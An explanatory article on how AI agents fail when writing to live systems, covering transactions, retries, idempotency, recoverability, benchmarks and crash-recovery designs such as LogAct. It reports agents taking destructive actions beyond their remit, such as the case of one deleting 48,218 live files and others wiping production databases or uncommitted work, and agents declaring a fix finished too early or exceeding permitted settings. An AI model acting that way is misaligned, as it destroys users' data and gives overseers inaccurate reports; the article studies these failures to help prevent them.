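# How AI agents fail when they change live systems: crashes, duplicated actions and unsafe shortcuts

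## How an agent changes a live system

An AI agent is a large language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. This program, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls (requests for a specific function, such as a database query), keeps the session history and may retry failed calls. Agents now work on production systems, the live systems and data that users or a business depend on. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) mentions agents that publish posts, charge cards, send email, open tickets and trigger deployments.

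Every action an agent takes on a live system is either a read or a write. A read returns information without changing the system. A write changes the system's state, such as by adding a row to a database, deleting a file or charging a card. Writes cause the damage, but often because the agent relied on an outdated read or never made the read it needed.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, such as "I added the file you wanted". Bolin calls everything from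 the user's request to that message a "turn", which can include hundreds of tool calls.

The closing message ends the turn even if it is false. Bolin's account of the loop describes no separate step in which the harness checks the message against the system's state.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues at Meta, 2026) divides an agent's actions into fixed tool calls to outside services and code that the model writes on the spot and the harness runs in an interpreter. With fixed tool calls, the model typically sees the result of one write before it chooses the next. With generated code, a single pass through the loop can make thousands of writes, and the model sees only what the code printed.

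### An example: moving 1,000 attachments

An invented example makes the mechanics easier to follow. A company keeps its customers' attachments (scanned contracts, photographs, invoices) inside a table of a PostgreSQL database. The table has grown too large, so an engineer asks an agent to move the attachments of 1,000 customer records, one file each, to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service. For each record the agent has to:

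1. copy the file to S3;
2. update the pointer, which is the field in the customer's record that tells the company's software where to find the file;
3. delete the original from the table.

That makes 3,000 writes, not counting any reads to check the work. The agent could make 3,000 separate tool calls, but the history would probably become too long for the model to process at once. More likely, it writes a script that loops over the records and runs it in a single call. This is quicker and cheaper, but if the script crashes at record 612, the model may get back only an error message.

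### Four places where a write can fail

Suppose the job has reached record 412 and the next write is the pointer update. The model, the harness, the network and the database all take part in that write, and any one of them can fail while the other three work.

The model can propose the wrong command. It may name record 421 by mistake, point the customer's record at a file that S3 never received, or target the live database when the engineer meant a test copy. The rest of the chain then carries out the wrong command without an error.

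Balakrishnan and colleagues describe how a harness can lose track of its progress. The machine may reboot, which erases the program's memory. It may fail permanently, which also destroys its local files. Or the network may cut it off, so that it appears to have failed but later reconnects. Any of these can happen partway through a block of generated code and may leave what they call "a half-migrated database". Even a harness that never crashes loses detail on a long job. A model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can process in one call. Once a session passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, which may omit the result for record 412.

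The harness also does not necessarily restrict the tools it calls. Codex applies its sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access, only to its own tool for running shell commands. Agents reach many outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, and Bolin notes that these tools have to enforce their own guardrails. The safety of a database tool connected this way therefore depends on how its developers built it.

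The network can lose the request on its way to the database or the reply on its way back. The network or a queue can also deliver one request twice (redelivery), and the caller still sees an ordinary success. The service can reject the command, carry out only part of a batch, or accept the request and complete it long after the harness has stopped waiting.

The model receives nothing from any of this except the text that the harness adds to the prompt. A more capable model will propose fewer wrong commands, but machines can still crash and networks can still fail. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that "even an omniscient and omnipotent agent is subject to failures and asynchrony."

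### What a database and an object store can change in one step

Databases have long used transactions to handle operations that stop partway. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* defines a transaction as several steps bundled into one operation that happens completely or not at all. Its example is a payment of $100 from Alice to Bob, which takes four updates: Alice's balance, her branch's total, Bob's balance and his branch's total. The bank's program sends BEGIN, then the four updates, then COMMIT. If something fails before the commit, none of the updates takes effect. If the program finds partway through that Alice's balance has gone negative, it can send ROLLBACK to cancel all the updates. The changes become visible to other transactions all at once, when the transaction commits. A crash cannot undo a commit that the database has acknowledged, because PostgreSQL records the changes on disk, in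 a write-ahead log, before acknowledging it.

An agent gets this protection only for the statements it groups into a transaction. PostgreSQL treats each ungrouped statement as a separate transaction, so if an agent sends 1,000 pointer updates without BEGIN and stops after 600, those 600 stay. Some client libraries (the code programs use to talk to a database) add BEGIN and COMMIT automatically, so the agent has to check whether its library does.

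Amazon S3 is an object store, a service that keeps whole files under names. According to Amazon's guide *What is Amazon S3?*, an update to a single file is atomic, meaning that a program reading the file during the update gets either the old version or the new one, never a mixture. But S3 cannot update several files atomically. Its Batch Operations feature lets a single request start work on billions of files, and such a job can stop with some files changed and others not.

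The guide also warns that S3 does not lock a file while a program writes to it. If two programs write to the same name simultaneously, the request with the later timestamp wins. AWS's *Building multi-writer applications on Amazon S3 using native controls* describes a partial solution, the conditional write, which goes through only if a stated condition holds. This helps when two programs compete for one file, but it cannot make changes to two files, or to a file and a database row, succeed or fail together.

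### Why no transaction covers both

In the attachment job, the pointer update and the deletion both happen in PostgreSQL, so they can share a transaction. The copy happens in S3, so it cannot be part of that transaction. A ROLLBACK cancels the database changes but leaves the copied file in S3. S3 also cannot by itself make the update of one file depend on the update of another, or on whether a database has committed.

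Engineers call this the dual write problem. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* illustrates it with a flight-booking service that saves a booking in its database and then notifies a payment service. If the database update fails but the service still sends the notification, the payment service processes a payment for a booking that does not exist. The booking service can also save the booking and then fail before it notifies the payment service.

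Some protocols let several systems commit a change together. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks every system to prepare its change and orders the commit only when all of them report that they are ready. But every system has to support the protocol. *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, a reference page for software designers, rules it out for a database paired with a message broker (a service that passes messages between programs) because one or both may not support it. The same problem applies here because, according to AWS's guide, S3's guarantee covers only one name at a time.

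So the agent has to copy and delete in separate steps, and the order matters. If it is interrupted between them, copying first leaves an extra file in S3, while deleting first can leave a customer with no file.

### Timeouts and repeated requests

A timeout is a limit on how long a caller waits for a reply. Suppose the harness sends the pointer update for record 412 and gets no reply within thirty seconds. The request may never have reached the database, or the database may have made the change and the reply was lost. The request may also still be on its way, in which case the change will land after the agent has moved on to something else, which is a late commit. The harness reports the same timeout to the model in each case. Li starts from the fundamental point that a caller in a distributed system (programs that work together over a network) cannot tell a lost request from a lost acknowledgement.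 Wrapping the update in a transaction does not help, since the reply to COMMIT can be lost too.

The agent can try to check whether a write took effect with a read-back, a query made after the write. Once S3 has confirmed a write, any later read returns the new data, but in other services reads can lag behind writes. In the simulated services that Li built to test agents, a search of the mail service's Sent folder runs two minutes behind.

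The agent can instead send the request again, which is safe if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, explains that a client can safely retry such a request when the first one may not have arrived. Setting the pointer of record 412 to a particular address is idempotent, but subtracting $100 from Alice's balance is not. In HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, PUT (store this under a given name) and DELETE requests are idempotent, while POST, which programs often use to create something new, is not guaranteed to be. A draft standard from the IETF, the body that sets internet protocols, explains that after a POST times out, the client has no information about whether the new item exists or whether a second attempt is safe.

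Small choices in a script can determine whether a write is safe to repeat. A script that uploads each attachment under a fixed name, such as the customer's number, can repeat the upload without harm, but one that generates a new name for each attempt can leave another copy behind with every retry.

Systems follow different rules for repeating requests. Under at-most-once execution, the caller never repeats a write whose outcome is unclear, so some writes may never happen. Balakrishnan and colleagues choose this rule for restarting the part of an agent that runs commands, because commands to outside systems are not necessarily idempotent. Under at-least-once execution, the sender repeats a request until it receives an acknowledgement, so the same request may be carried out more than once. Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, describes a typical case in one of its courses, where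 a receiver fails while processing a message, restarts, and gets the same message again. Requests can also be repeated without the agent asking, since AWS's own programming libraries for S3 retry automatically and one call from the agent may send several requests.

People usually want exactly-once execution, in which each intended effect happens exactly one time. To pass Li's test for it, an effect must be in place the required number of times at the end of the task, and must not have occurred more often than that over the whole run. A double charge therefore fails the test even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer did pay twice. Services can get close to exactly-once execution by accepting an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If a write is already idempotent, at-least-once delivery gives the same final state as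 exactly-once execution without a key.

What an agent can do about a write whose outcome is unclear therefore depends on the tool contract, which states whether a caller can safely repeat a write, check it afterwards or undo it. Among Li's simulated services, a refund is safe to repeat, but every call to send an email sends another one, which can't be recalled.

### Five ways an ordinary job goes wrong

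None of this requires an attacker. In the attachment job a legitimate user makes a reasonable request and the agent works at it; nobody has planted false instructions in a file or stolen a password. Harm can still come about in five ways:

1. The operation stops halfway. The agent has moved 600 records, record 601 has a copy in S3 but an old pointer, and 399 remain untouched.
2. An action happens twice. A timeout hides a copy that succeeded, and the retry stores the same file under a second name.
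3. Several agents redo or overwrite each other's work. A second agent starts from a list of records that it read an hour ago and moves files that the first has already moved.
4. A command reaches the wrong system. The deletions run against the live table when the engineer meant a test copy.
5. The agent takes an unsafe shortcut, a faster route to the visible goal that leaves out a check, backup, permission or waiting period. It deletes all 1,000 originals in one statement without confirming that the copies in S3 are complete.

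## Why production fails differently from a code repository

Pinto (2026) points out in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* that researchers have mostly measured how well coding agents write code, and much less how well they handle running systems. Coding agents work in a repository, a folder of source code and its history. Git, the most common program for keeping that history, saves a version called a commit whenever a developer asks, and the developer can restore any commit later. The agent edits a private copy of the folder, so its changes reach other people only when someone shares them, and users only when someone deploys the code.

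Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that an agent's failures are "tractable" in this setting but "daunting" when the agent acts on many services that each keep their own data and that other people are using. In their example, an agent mistakenly starts deleting a job on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, along with the job's databases, metadata and monitoring records. Nobody can pause the whole system and restore it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its entire state. There may be too much state to save, and saving it might mean halting every other agent that uses the same services. After a restore, a language model also may not take the same steps again.

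This argument is based on how the systems work, without measurements of the difference between production and a code repository. The easy case, the repository, also assumes a single agent, a limited task and a sandbox, as well as Git.

### The two settings compared

| | Code repository | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees a change | The agent and its user, until someone shares it | Every user and program that reads the data |
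| Earlier versions | Git keeps every committed version | A write usually replaces the old value, so recovery depends on backups |
| Checking a change | The agent can rerun the tests as often as it likes | Some faults appear only under live traffic |
| Other writers | Usually none in the same working copy | Customers, staff, scheduled jobs and other agents |
| Effects outside the system | Usually none before deployment | Emails, charges and deployments go out immediately |

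*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which staged 90 failures on running test systems, includes an example for the row on checking. The researchers set a hotel-booking application to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times. They sent it 3,000 requests per second and then briefly overloaded its processors. The requests timed out and retried together, and the retries kept the application overloaded after the original stress had ended. A test that sends one request at a time would probably pass with the same settings. Removing the trigger doesn't end this kind of failure, whereas restoring a broken source file usually fixes the file.

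### One wrong deletion in each setting

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete the attachments of closed accounts, and the agent writes a filter that also matches 1,000 open ones.

If the attachments are sample files in a repository, `git status` lists the deleted files, and any test that opens one of them fails within minutes. One command restores them from the last commit. If the engineer misses the deletion and pushes it, a colleague can still recover the files from the history a month later.

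When an agent deletes rows from the live customer table, PostgreSQL reports how many it deleted, which looks like success. An agent that opened a transaction can compare this number with the number it expected and roll back if they differ. After it commits, no failing test reveals the mistake. The company finds out when a customer can't open a contract, perhaps three days later. Restoring the whole database from an older backup would bring back the contracts but erase three days of everyone else's work. So the engineer has to load the backup into a separate database, find the missing rows, copy them across, and deal by hand with customers who have already uploaded replacements. If an automatic job has emailed the 1,000 customers to ask for their documents again, restoring the data won't unsend those emails.

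*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows on a small scale how undoing an agent's change can destroy work done after it. An agent edited a text file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful procedure merged the changes and removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits fell on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. In a similar test with SQLite, a small database, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed that row and left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted. The tests were hand-picked and had no simultaneous writers, so they show that an undo can destroy later work but not how often it does.

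### Eight incidents in a live database

Pinto worked at a large technology company whose system has sent about 3.3 million marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and email. Over ten days, Pinto and the team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to diagnose and fix eight database incidents. Pinto then reconstructed the agent's actions from its session transcripts, the commit history and the deployment records.

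In development the agent had everything a developer has, including all 406,000 lines of code, the tests and a local database. In production it could search some of the logs and write database queries, but a human had to run the queries through a read-only connection. It could not look up the current contents of a row, watch live throughput or see which transactions were holding locks at a given moment (a lock makes other transactions wait for data that one transaction is using).

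In one incident, part of the program held a lock on a database row that its own next step needed, so that step timed out. The agent guessed that saving a status earlier would release the lock. The team shipped that change, and the logs showed 12 more failures in six minutes. Only the third commit fixed the problem. Even to see the locks, the agent had to write a probe and have it deployed.

Another incident involved a deadlock, in which two transactions each hold a lock that the other needs. PostgreSQL had logged a full report of the transactions involved, but the agent could read only the application's log, which cut the report off partway. The agent could not find the cause, so it added a retry. The retry began with a rollback that wiped out other uncommitted work, and the agent had to correct that too.

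These failures appeared only when many transactions ran at once on production's data. The local database couldn't reproduce that, so the agent could test a fix only by having it deployed and watching live traffic. A wrong guess in a repository means another test run, but here each change needed a second developer's approval and then took roughly twelve minutes to go through a delivery pipeline of about twenty stages. The queue of unsent messages could grow in the meantime. The eight incidents took 22 fix commits, and the team deployed to production two to four times on every incident day.

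All eight incidents happened in the same production system. Only the five that depended on simultaneous activity began with a wrong diagnosis. In the other three, the agent already had the evidence it needed, although in one the team fixed only the symptom.

Pinto concludes that access to production limited the agent more than its reasoning did, but the evidence for this is thin. In four of the five harder incidents, Pinto also found a reasoning error. In one, the agent tested and discarded six explanations for slow sending before it looked at a limit set in the repository's own configuration. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weights DeepSeek model, and Pinto didn't record which model made which guess, so a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes. Pinto also directed the agent and was the only person to classify its errors. Even a model that made fewer wrong guesses would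 still need a deployment to test a fix for a fault that only live traffic can produce.

### Repositories lose work too

Git can restore only what someone has committed, not later edits or files nobody has added to it. The blog post *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (2026) collects three user reports of Claude Code destroying uncommitted work with Git commands.

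A much larger loss came to light in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software that analyses stock-option data. The agent was supposed to test the repairs on copies and leave the working files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last one, it had to rebuild the test copy, and it began by clearing out the old one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location on the computer, in this case the developer's live files.

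Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent had written its own deletion script. The script was meant to skip symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but it followed the junctions. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old test copy and 48,218 were live.

The script also destroyed the local Git history, which Git keeps in a subfolder of the project. Git's index, which lists the tracked files, survived, so Git could still show thousands of filenames but could not restore their contents. Claude Code's undo feature would not have helped. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* cites the product's documentation, which says the feature covers changes made with the agent's file-editing tools but not deletions made by shell commands.

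Pushing the work to GitHub, a service that hosts copies of repositories, would probably have saved only a fraction of it, though Reddit users blamed the developer for not doing so. The surviving index listed 7,221 paths, according to Centrum.cz. If the index was complete, at least 40,997 of the lost files were not tracked by Git, so a copy on GitHub would not have contained them, though an ordinary backup on another machine could have.

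The only source for this account is one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's first report, headlined *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, said the agent had "allegedly" deleted the files. The later report quotes neither Anthropic nor anyone who examined the computer. The numbers are consistent and the mechanism is plausible, but the account is unconfirmed.

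Some alarming Git accidents lose no data. In spikelab's *claude code ate my repo*, a blogger describes finding 876 files untracked after a commit they attribute to Claude. The files were still on disk and the commit history was intact.

### Is recoverability the better dividing line?

The September deletion removed the Git history along with the files because both were in the same project folder. *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (Infobae, 2026) therefore distinguishes a Git repository from an independent backup. Production backups can have the same weakness. *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) links to a report of an agent that deleted a production database along with its snapshots.

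Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

These three conditions distinguish the cases better than the location of the change does. A committed file in a private repository normally meets all three, but an uncommitted edit fails the first, as do the 48,218 files. A PostgreSQL update meets all three while its transaction is open, and may still meet them afterwards if someone saved the old values or the database keeps snapshots. In the SQLite tests, the researchers used saved values to reverse a committed update, and the reversal did not overwrite the row if someone had changed it since. An email to a customer fails the third condition wherever the agent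 sends it from.

Git's advantage also shrinks when a second person commits to the same branch. In another of their tests, an agent made a commit, a colleague made one on top of it, and the researchers ran the standard undo. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk.

When a system can't be restored exactly, a compensating action may still help. This is a later write that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, and classifies completed financial settlements as irreversible.

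Whether a system can be recovered is harder to judge than whether it is live. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can call. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same, while 67 became more pessimistic. An operator can usually tell easily that a database is live, but finding out whether its backup works means trying to restore from it. Until someone has done that, it makes sense to treat production as dangerous.

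Recoverability mostly determines whether a mistake in production becomes permanent, but how long the mistake does harm depends on how soon someone can see it. Pinto's team could replace a bad code change with another deployment, but had difficulty finding the right change. Even a perfect backup of the customer table wouldn't help the customer who needed a contract on the second day.

### What repository benchmarks leave out

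SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for coding agents, gives an agent a reported problem in a software project and runs tests on its patch. A pass is evidence that the agent can write a working change to files that nobody else is editing. Repairing a live system also means dealing with any damage the fault has already done.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 repair tasks in running business applications under continuous simulated traffic. An attempt passed only if the service stayed healthy for three minutes after the agent finished, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent left protected data and unrelated settings alone. The best configuration of model and settings passed 64.3% of its attempts.

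In 1,638 attempts, the agents carried out every action in the reference solution. A benchmark that checked only for those actions would have passed every attempt, but 672 (41%) failed. Of these, 340 failed only because the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a restart was still in progress when the agent said it was finished. More often, the fault had left a backlog or duplicated records that the agent hadn't cleared. Another 329 failed a safety check, in some cases because the agent fixed a connection limit and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

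The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and 13 of them use the same Slack-like application, so the exact pass rates may not carry over to other systems. But people can do this kind of work far more reliably. In DBA-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to live PostgreSQL databases cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system 17.9%.

Even benchmarks on running systems may make production look easier than it is. Pinto notes that when researchers inject a fault, the evidence of it is in the monitoring data for the agent to find. In a real concurrency failure, the lock may be gone before anyone looks, and no log may have recorded what held it.

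## Crashes and half-finished operations

A crash can erase the agent's record of what it was doing, and it can leave the live system half-changed, a state known as partial completion. Either problem can occur without the other, and a tool that fixes one may not fix the other.

The attachment job moves 1,000 files from a PostgreSQL table to Amazon S3. If something fails partway through, what remains depends on which part stopped. If a call to the model fails, the agent has made no new write, and the harness can send the prompt again. If the harness crashes, every write so far stays in place, but the session history is lost unless the harness saved it elsewhere. A script that the harness had started may keep running with nothing to read its output. If the machine fails, the script stops too. If PostgreSQL crashes, the agent still has its full history, but the database discards any uncommitted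 changes.

### Saving the agent's memory

Memory loss is the easier problem to solve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first ran the session history, the harness and the agent's workspace in one container, an isolated environment for running programs. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then moved the history to a log outside the container, where the harness now records each event. When a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

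The log gives the new harness everything the old one recorded. But if the last event is "run the migration script" and no result follows, the log doesn't show how many records the script moved.

Files need protection as well, because a write can stop partway through. In *Resilient Write*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) present a tool server that coding agents can use instead of their ordinary file-writing tool. They built it after an agent tried to save a technical report containing the first few characters of an API key. A content filter rejected the text without an error message. The agent sent the same text five times over about two minutes and had no saved copy of the draft.

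The server first writes the new text to a temporary file and forces it onto the disk. It reads the file back, compares its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) with the hash of the new text, and renames the temporary file over the old one. The rename happens in a single step, so a crash leaves either the old file or the new one. For a long document, the agent can save numbered chunks. If the fifth of eight fails, the first four are already on disk.

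The agent writes a handoff file in case its session is lost. The file lists the finished work, the next steps and the hashes of the files in their last good state. An agent that takes over gets a warning if any of those files has changed since. In a handoff test with three attempts per model, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models passed every time, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano failed every time.

Agyemang and colleagues also claim a fiftyfold cut in the chance of data loss, from 5% to 0.1%, but they estimated both numbers instead of measuring them, with help from a small language model that ranked the failures by severity. They also acknowledge a gap that matters more in production. Each file changes atomically, but if the agent crashes after changing two of three related files, the server cannot restore a consistent set.

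### One record, stopped at every point

The attachment job has the same gap between systems that share no transaction. If the script copies the file, updates the pointer and then deletes the original, a crash can leave a record in one of four states:

1. Untouched. The file is in the table and the pointer leads there.
2. Copied. The file is in both places and the pointer still leads to the table.
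3. Repointed. The file is in both places and the pointer leads to S3.
4. Finished. The file is only in S3 and the pointer leads there.

The customer can open the file in all four states. A crash in the middle wastes some storage, and an agent can work out what to do next by checking where the pointer leads and whether S3 holds a complete copy. Putting the update and the deletion in one transaction removes state 3, but then the agent can't test the new pointer while the original still exists.

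Other orders are worse:

| Order of writes | Stopped after the first write | Stopped after the second write |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, update, delete | Spare copy in S3 | Spare original in the table |
| Update, copy, delete | Pointer leads to a missing S3 file; the original is safe | Spare original in the table |
| Copy, delete, update | Spare copy in S3 | Pointer leads to an empty field; the file is in S3 |
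| Delete, copy, update | The file may exist only in the script's memory | Pointer leads to an empty field; the file is in S3 |

A script that deletes first has to hold the file in memory or in a temporary location until the upload finishes. If the script crashes while the only copy is in memory, the customer's contract is lost. The second and third orders can make a file unavailable without destroying it, though finding it again may take work. If the script gave the S3 copy a random name and crashed before recording the name, someone has to open the file to learn whose it is.

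Copying a file before deleting the original is safe only if the copy succeeds. A script that ignores a failed upload and deletes the original still loses the file.

The engineer can also choose whether the agent finishes each record before starting the next or finishes each stage for all 1,000 records before moving on. If the agent works record by record, a crash leaves at most one record half-finished. Working in stages can leave hundreds of records copied but not repointed, and it needs space for two copies of everything. But the deletions all come last, so someone can check the copies before the agent deletes any originals.

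### The arithmetic of a long job

Suppose that each write has a 0.1% chance of interruption, independent of the others. This number is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. The chance that all 3,000 writes finish without an interruption is

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. A job that had to start over after every interruption would need around 20 attempts on average. One that could resume would have to recover about three times. At a tenth of the interruption rate, the chance of an uninterrupted run rises to 74%.

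Under the same assumption, deleting first would lose the company one file per job on average, with about a 63% chance of losing at least one. This is because there are 1,000 moments when a file exists only in the script's memory, and the estimate assumes that an interruption at any of them destroys the file and the job then resumes. These figures are only a rough guide, since real crashes tend to come in clusters, for example during an outage. Still, an agent that runs such jobs every week should expect interruptions.

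### Four established ways to recover

Balakrishnan and colleagues review four ways conventional software survives crashes and argue that each depends on something an improvising agent lacks.

After a power failure, a database reads its write-ahead log and either completes or reverses each unfinished transaction. It can do this because the log entries have a fixed format. If an entry is "change the pointer in row 412 from A to B", the database can set the pointer to B to complete the change or to A to reverse it. An agent's action, however, can be any program. A log entry containing a forty-line script records what the agent meant to run, but there is no general procedure for reversing a script's effects.

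Replicated state machines protect a service against the permanent loss of a machine. Several machines each keep a full copy of the data and execute the same commands in the same order, so any of them can take over. A new machine can catch up by replaying the commands from the beginning. An agent has no private copy of the customer table or S3 to rebuild this way, and replaying its commands would send emails and charge cards a second time.

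A program that uses checkpoints reloads the latest one after a crash and repeats the work done since then. Nobody can restore a whole production system this way, as the earlier Kubernetes example showed. On a smaller scale, *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's history and environment to the same checkpoint, but it must control that environment, so it can't restore a mail service or a bank. The agent may also word its next request differently after a restore. A service that screens out duplicates can then treat a repeated payment as a new one, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in a small test reported in *ACRFence*.

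Durable workflows come closest to what an agent needs. The companies Temporal and Restate make software for running them. A developer splits a program into steps that interact with outside systems and coordinating code that decides which step comes next. The system saves the result of each finished step. After a crash, it reruns the coordinating code from the start, using the saved results instead of repeating the finished steps, until it reaches a step with no saved result.

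According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, this requires a developer to lay out the sequence of steps in advance and write a compensating action for each. The vendors dispute the need to plan ahead. Temporal (2025) explains that only the coordinating code must be deterministic, meaning it makes the same choices whenever it receives the same results. A loop that gets the next action from the model and carries it out meets this condition, because the system saves the model's outputs like any other result.

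Temporal gives the example of a travel agent program that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before it finds a hotel. A record of its decision lets the restarted program look for a hotel in Whistler, whereas without one it might book flights to Japan. Restate's *Agentic Workflows Are Just Code* says that Restate's system doesn't need a workflow defined up front.

Both companies have a product to sell, but their argument here is sound because it follows from how replay works. The other half of the objection still holds, because a history of saved results doesn't include instructions for undoing a script that the model made up on the spot.

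### What happens inside a step

A durable workflow records only which steps have finished, so a crash during a step is still a problem. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker program that completes a step and crashes just before reporting it. The workflow's history contains no result, so the system runs the step again. Mistral, which offers a similar system, warns that it can also retry a step that has already made some of its changes.

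If the whole attachment script counts as one step and crashes at record 612, the system starts it again at record 1. Fixed names make an upload safe to repeat only while the original still exists, and the first 611 originals are no longer in the table. A carelessly written script might read those empty fields and upload them to S3 under the same names, replacing 611 good copies with empty files.

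Temporal recommends smaller steps, so that only the failed one runs again. Splitting the attachment job into 3,000 steps that run one after another leaves at most one write whose outcome is unknown, but makes the history much longer. The developer also has to choose whether an interrupted step should run again. AWS's toolkit uses at-least-once execution by default. Its at-most-once setting records that a step is starting before running it, so that an interrupted attempt is not repeated. *Agent libOS* (2026) is more cautious and blocks automatic replay until a check provides enough evidence of what happened.

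That evidence has to come from the service that made the change. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that services should confirm when an effect has become durable and visible, not only when they accept a request.

Popular frameworks for building agents handle interruptions inconsistently. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) interrupted and restarted five of them, using scripted steps and no language model. LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat finished work after a planned pause, such as a wait for human approval, but it re-ran saved work after Khan killed the process. CrewAI 1.15.2 re-ran completed steps, even though its developers promise in the documentation that it will resume "without re-running completed work". One version of pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash mid-step.

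No two of the frameworks behaved alike, so a developer who moves a workflow from one to another may lose a guarantee without warning. Khan tested specific versions and does not estimate how often users run into these problems.

### LogAct: write down the plan, then act

LogAct, the system that Balakrishnan and colleagues built at Meta, combines parts of the older methods. An agent may not act until its intended action is in a durable log, which sits outside the process that will carry the action out. Each action goes through four stages:

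1. The model proposes an action, and a component called the Driver logs the model's output and the proposal, or "intention".
2. One or more Voters read the intention and log their votes. A Voter can be a fixed rule or another language model.
3. The Decider applies the voting policy and logs either a commit or an abort.
4. If the intention has a commit, the Executor carries it out and logs the result, which goes back to the model.

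Logging takes little storage or time. In a 30-second test in which an agent wrote, compiled and ran a small program, the log came to about 80 kilobytes, and most of the time went to waiting for the model.

After a crash, the Driver, the Voters and the Decider can reload a saved snapshot and replay the log from there. The log contains the model's earlier answers, so the Driver doesn't need to query the model for them again. The Executor follows the at-most-once rule, so it does not repeat the interrupted action when it restarts. It logs a notice of the restart, which the Driver passes to the model. The model then proposes new actions to read the log and inspect the environment. Once it has determined how far the interrupted action got, it can finish the work (roll forward) or reverse it (roll back). All these recovery actions also go through the Voters.

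In the attachment job, the recovering agent would find the script in the log with no result after it. It would query the table for pointers that lead to S3 and list the files stored there. Suppose it finds that 611 records are finished and that record 612 has a copy in S3 but still has its old pointer. Rolling forward means updating that pointer, deleting the original file and moving the remaining 388 files. Rolling back would mean copying 611 files back into the table, with all the risks of a second long job. The agent needs both the log, to learn what the script was for, and the live systems, to learn how far it got.

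Recovery must also handle an Executor that only appeared to be dead. A machine that lost its network connection may reconnect and continue deleting. The new Executor must therefore block the old one's access to the surrounding services, unless every write can safely be duplicated.

Balakrishnan and colleagues do not guarantee that recovery will leave a clean system, because a language model has to work out what happened. The model could misread what it finds, and a Voter could approve the wrong repair.

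### The checksum experiment

To test recovery, the researchers asked an agent to compute a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, for each of 2,000 folders in a large codebase. The task usually took one or two minutes. They repeated it until a run exceeded a three-minute limit, on the eighth try, and killed that agent after it had finished 1,184 folders.

A recovery agent then received the dead agent's logged intentions. Its instructions were to redo the last one, preferably without repeating any work, and to fix any obvious cause of slowness. It counted the lines in the output file and found that 816 folders remained. It also noticed that the old code listed and sorted every file in a folder before processing it, which was slow on a network drive, so it wrote a faster version and tested it on one folder. This recovery phase took 31 seconds, and the new code then processed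 the 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

The experiment shows that a model can resume an interrupted job from a log, but it was an easy case. It was a single run, chosen because it was slow, and the recovery agent knew from its instructions that it was recovering from a crash and should look for slow code. The task mostly involved reading. Its only lasting product was an output file with one line per finished folder, which gave a perfect record of progress, and computing a checksum twice would have done no harm. No Voters were active, since the policy committed every intention automatically. The paper's opening example, a half-migrated database, would have been a much harder test.

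### Code that is safe by accident

LogAct can log a whole script as one intention, so the damage from a crash still depends on how the model wrote the script. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) tested this by asking ten models to write code for 24 ordinary backend tasks, such as refunding an order, importing customers or sending queued emails. Nineteen tasks used a SQLite database, and eight of those also changed something outside it, such as a file or a mailbox. The other five used only files. The models wrote 9,100 solutions, each in a single answer without tools or tests.

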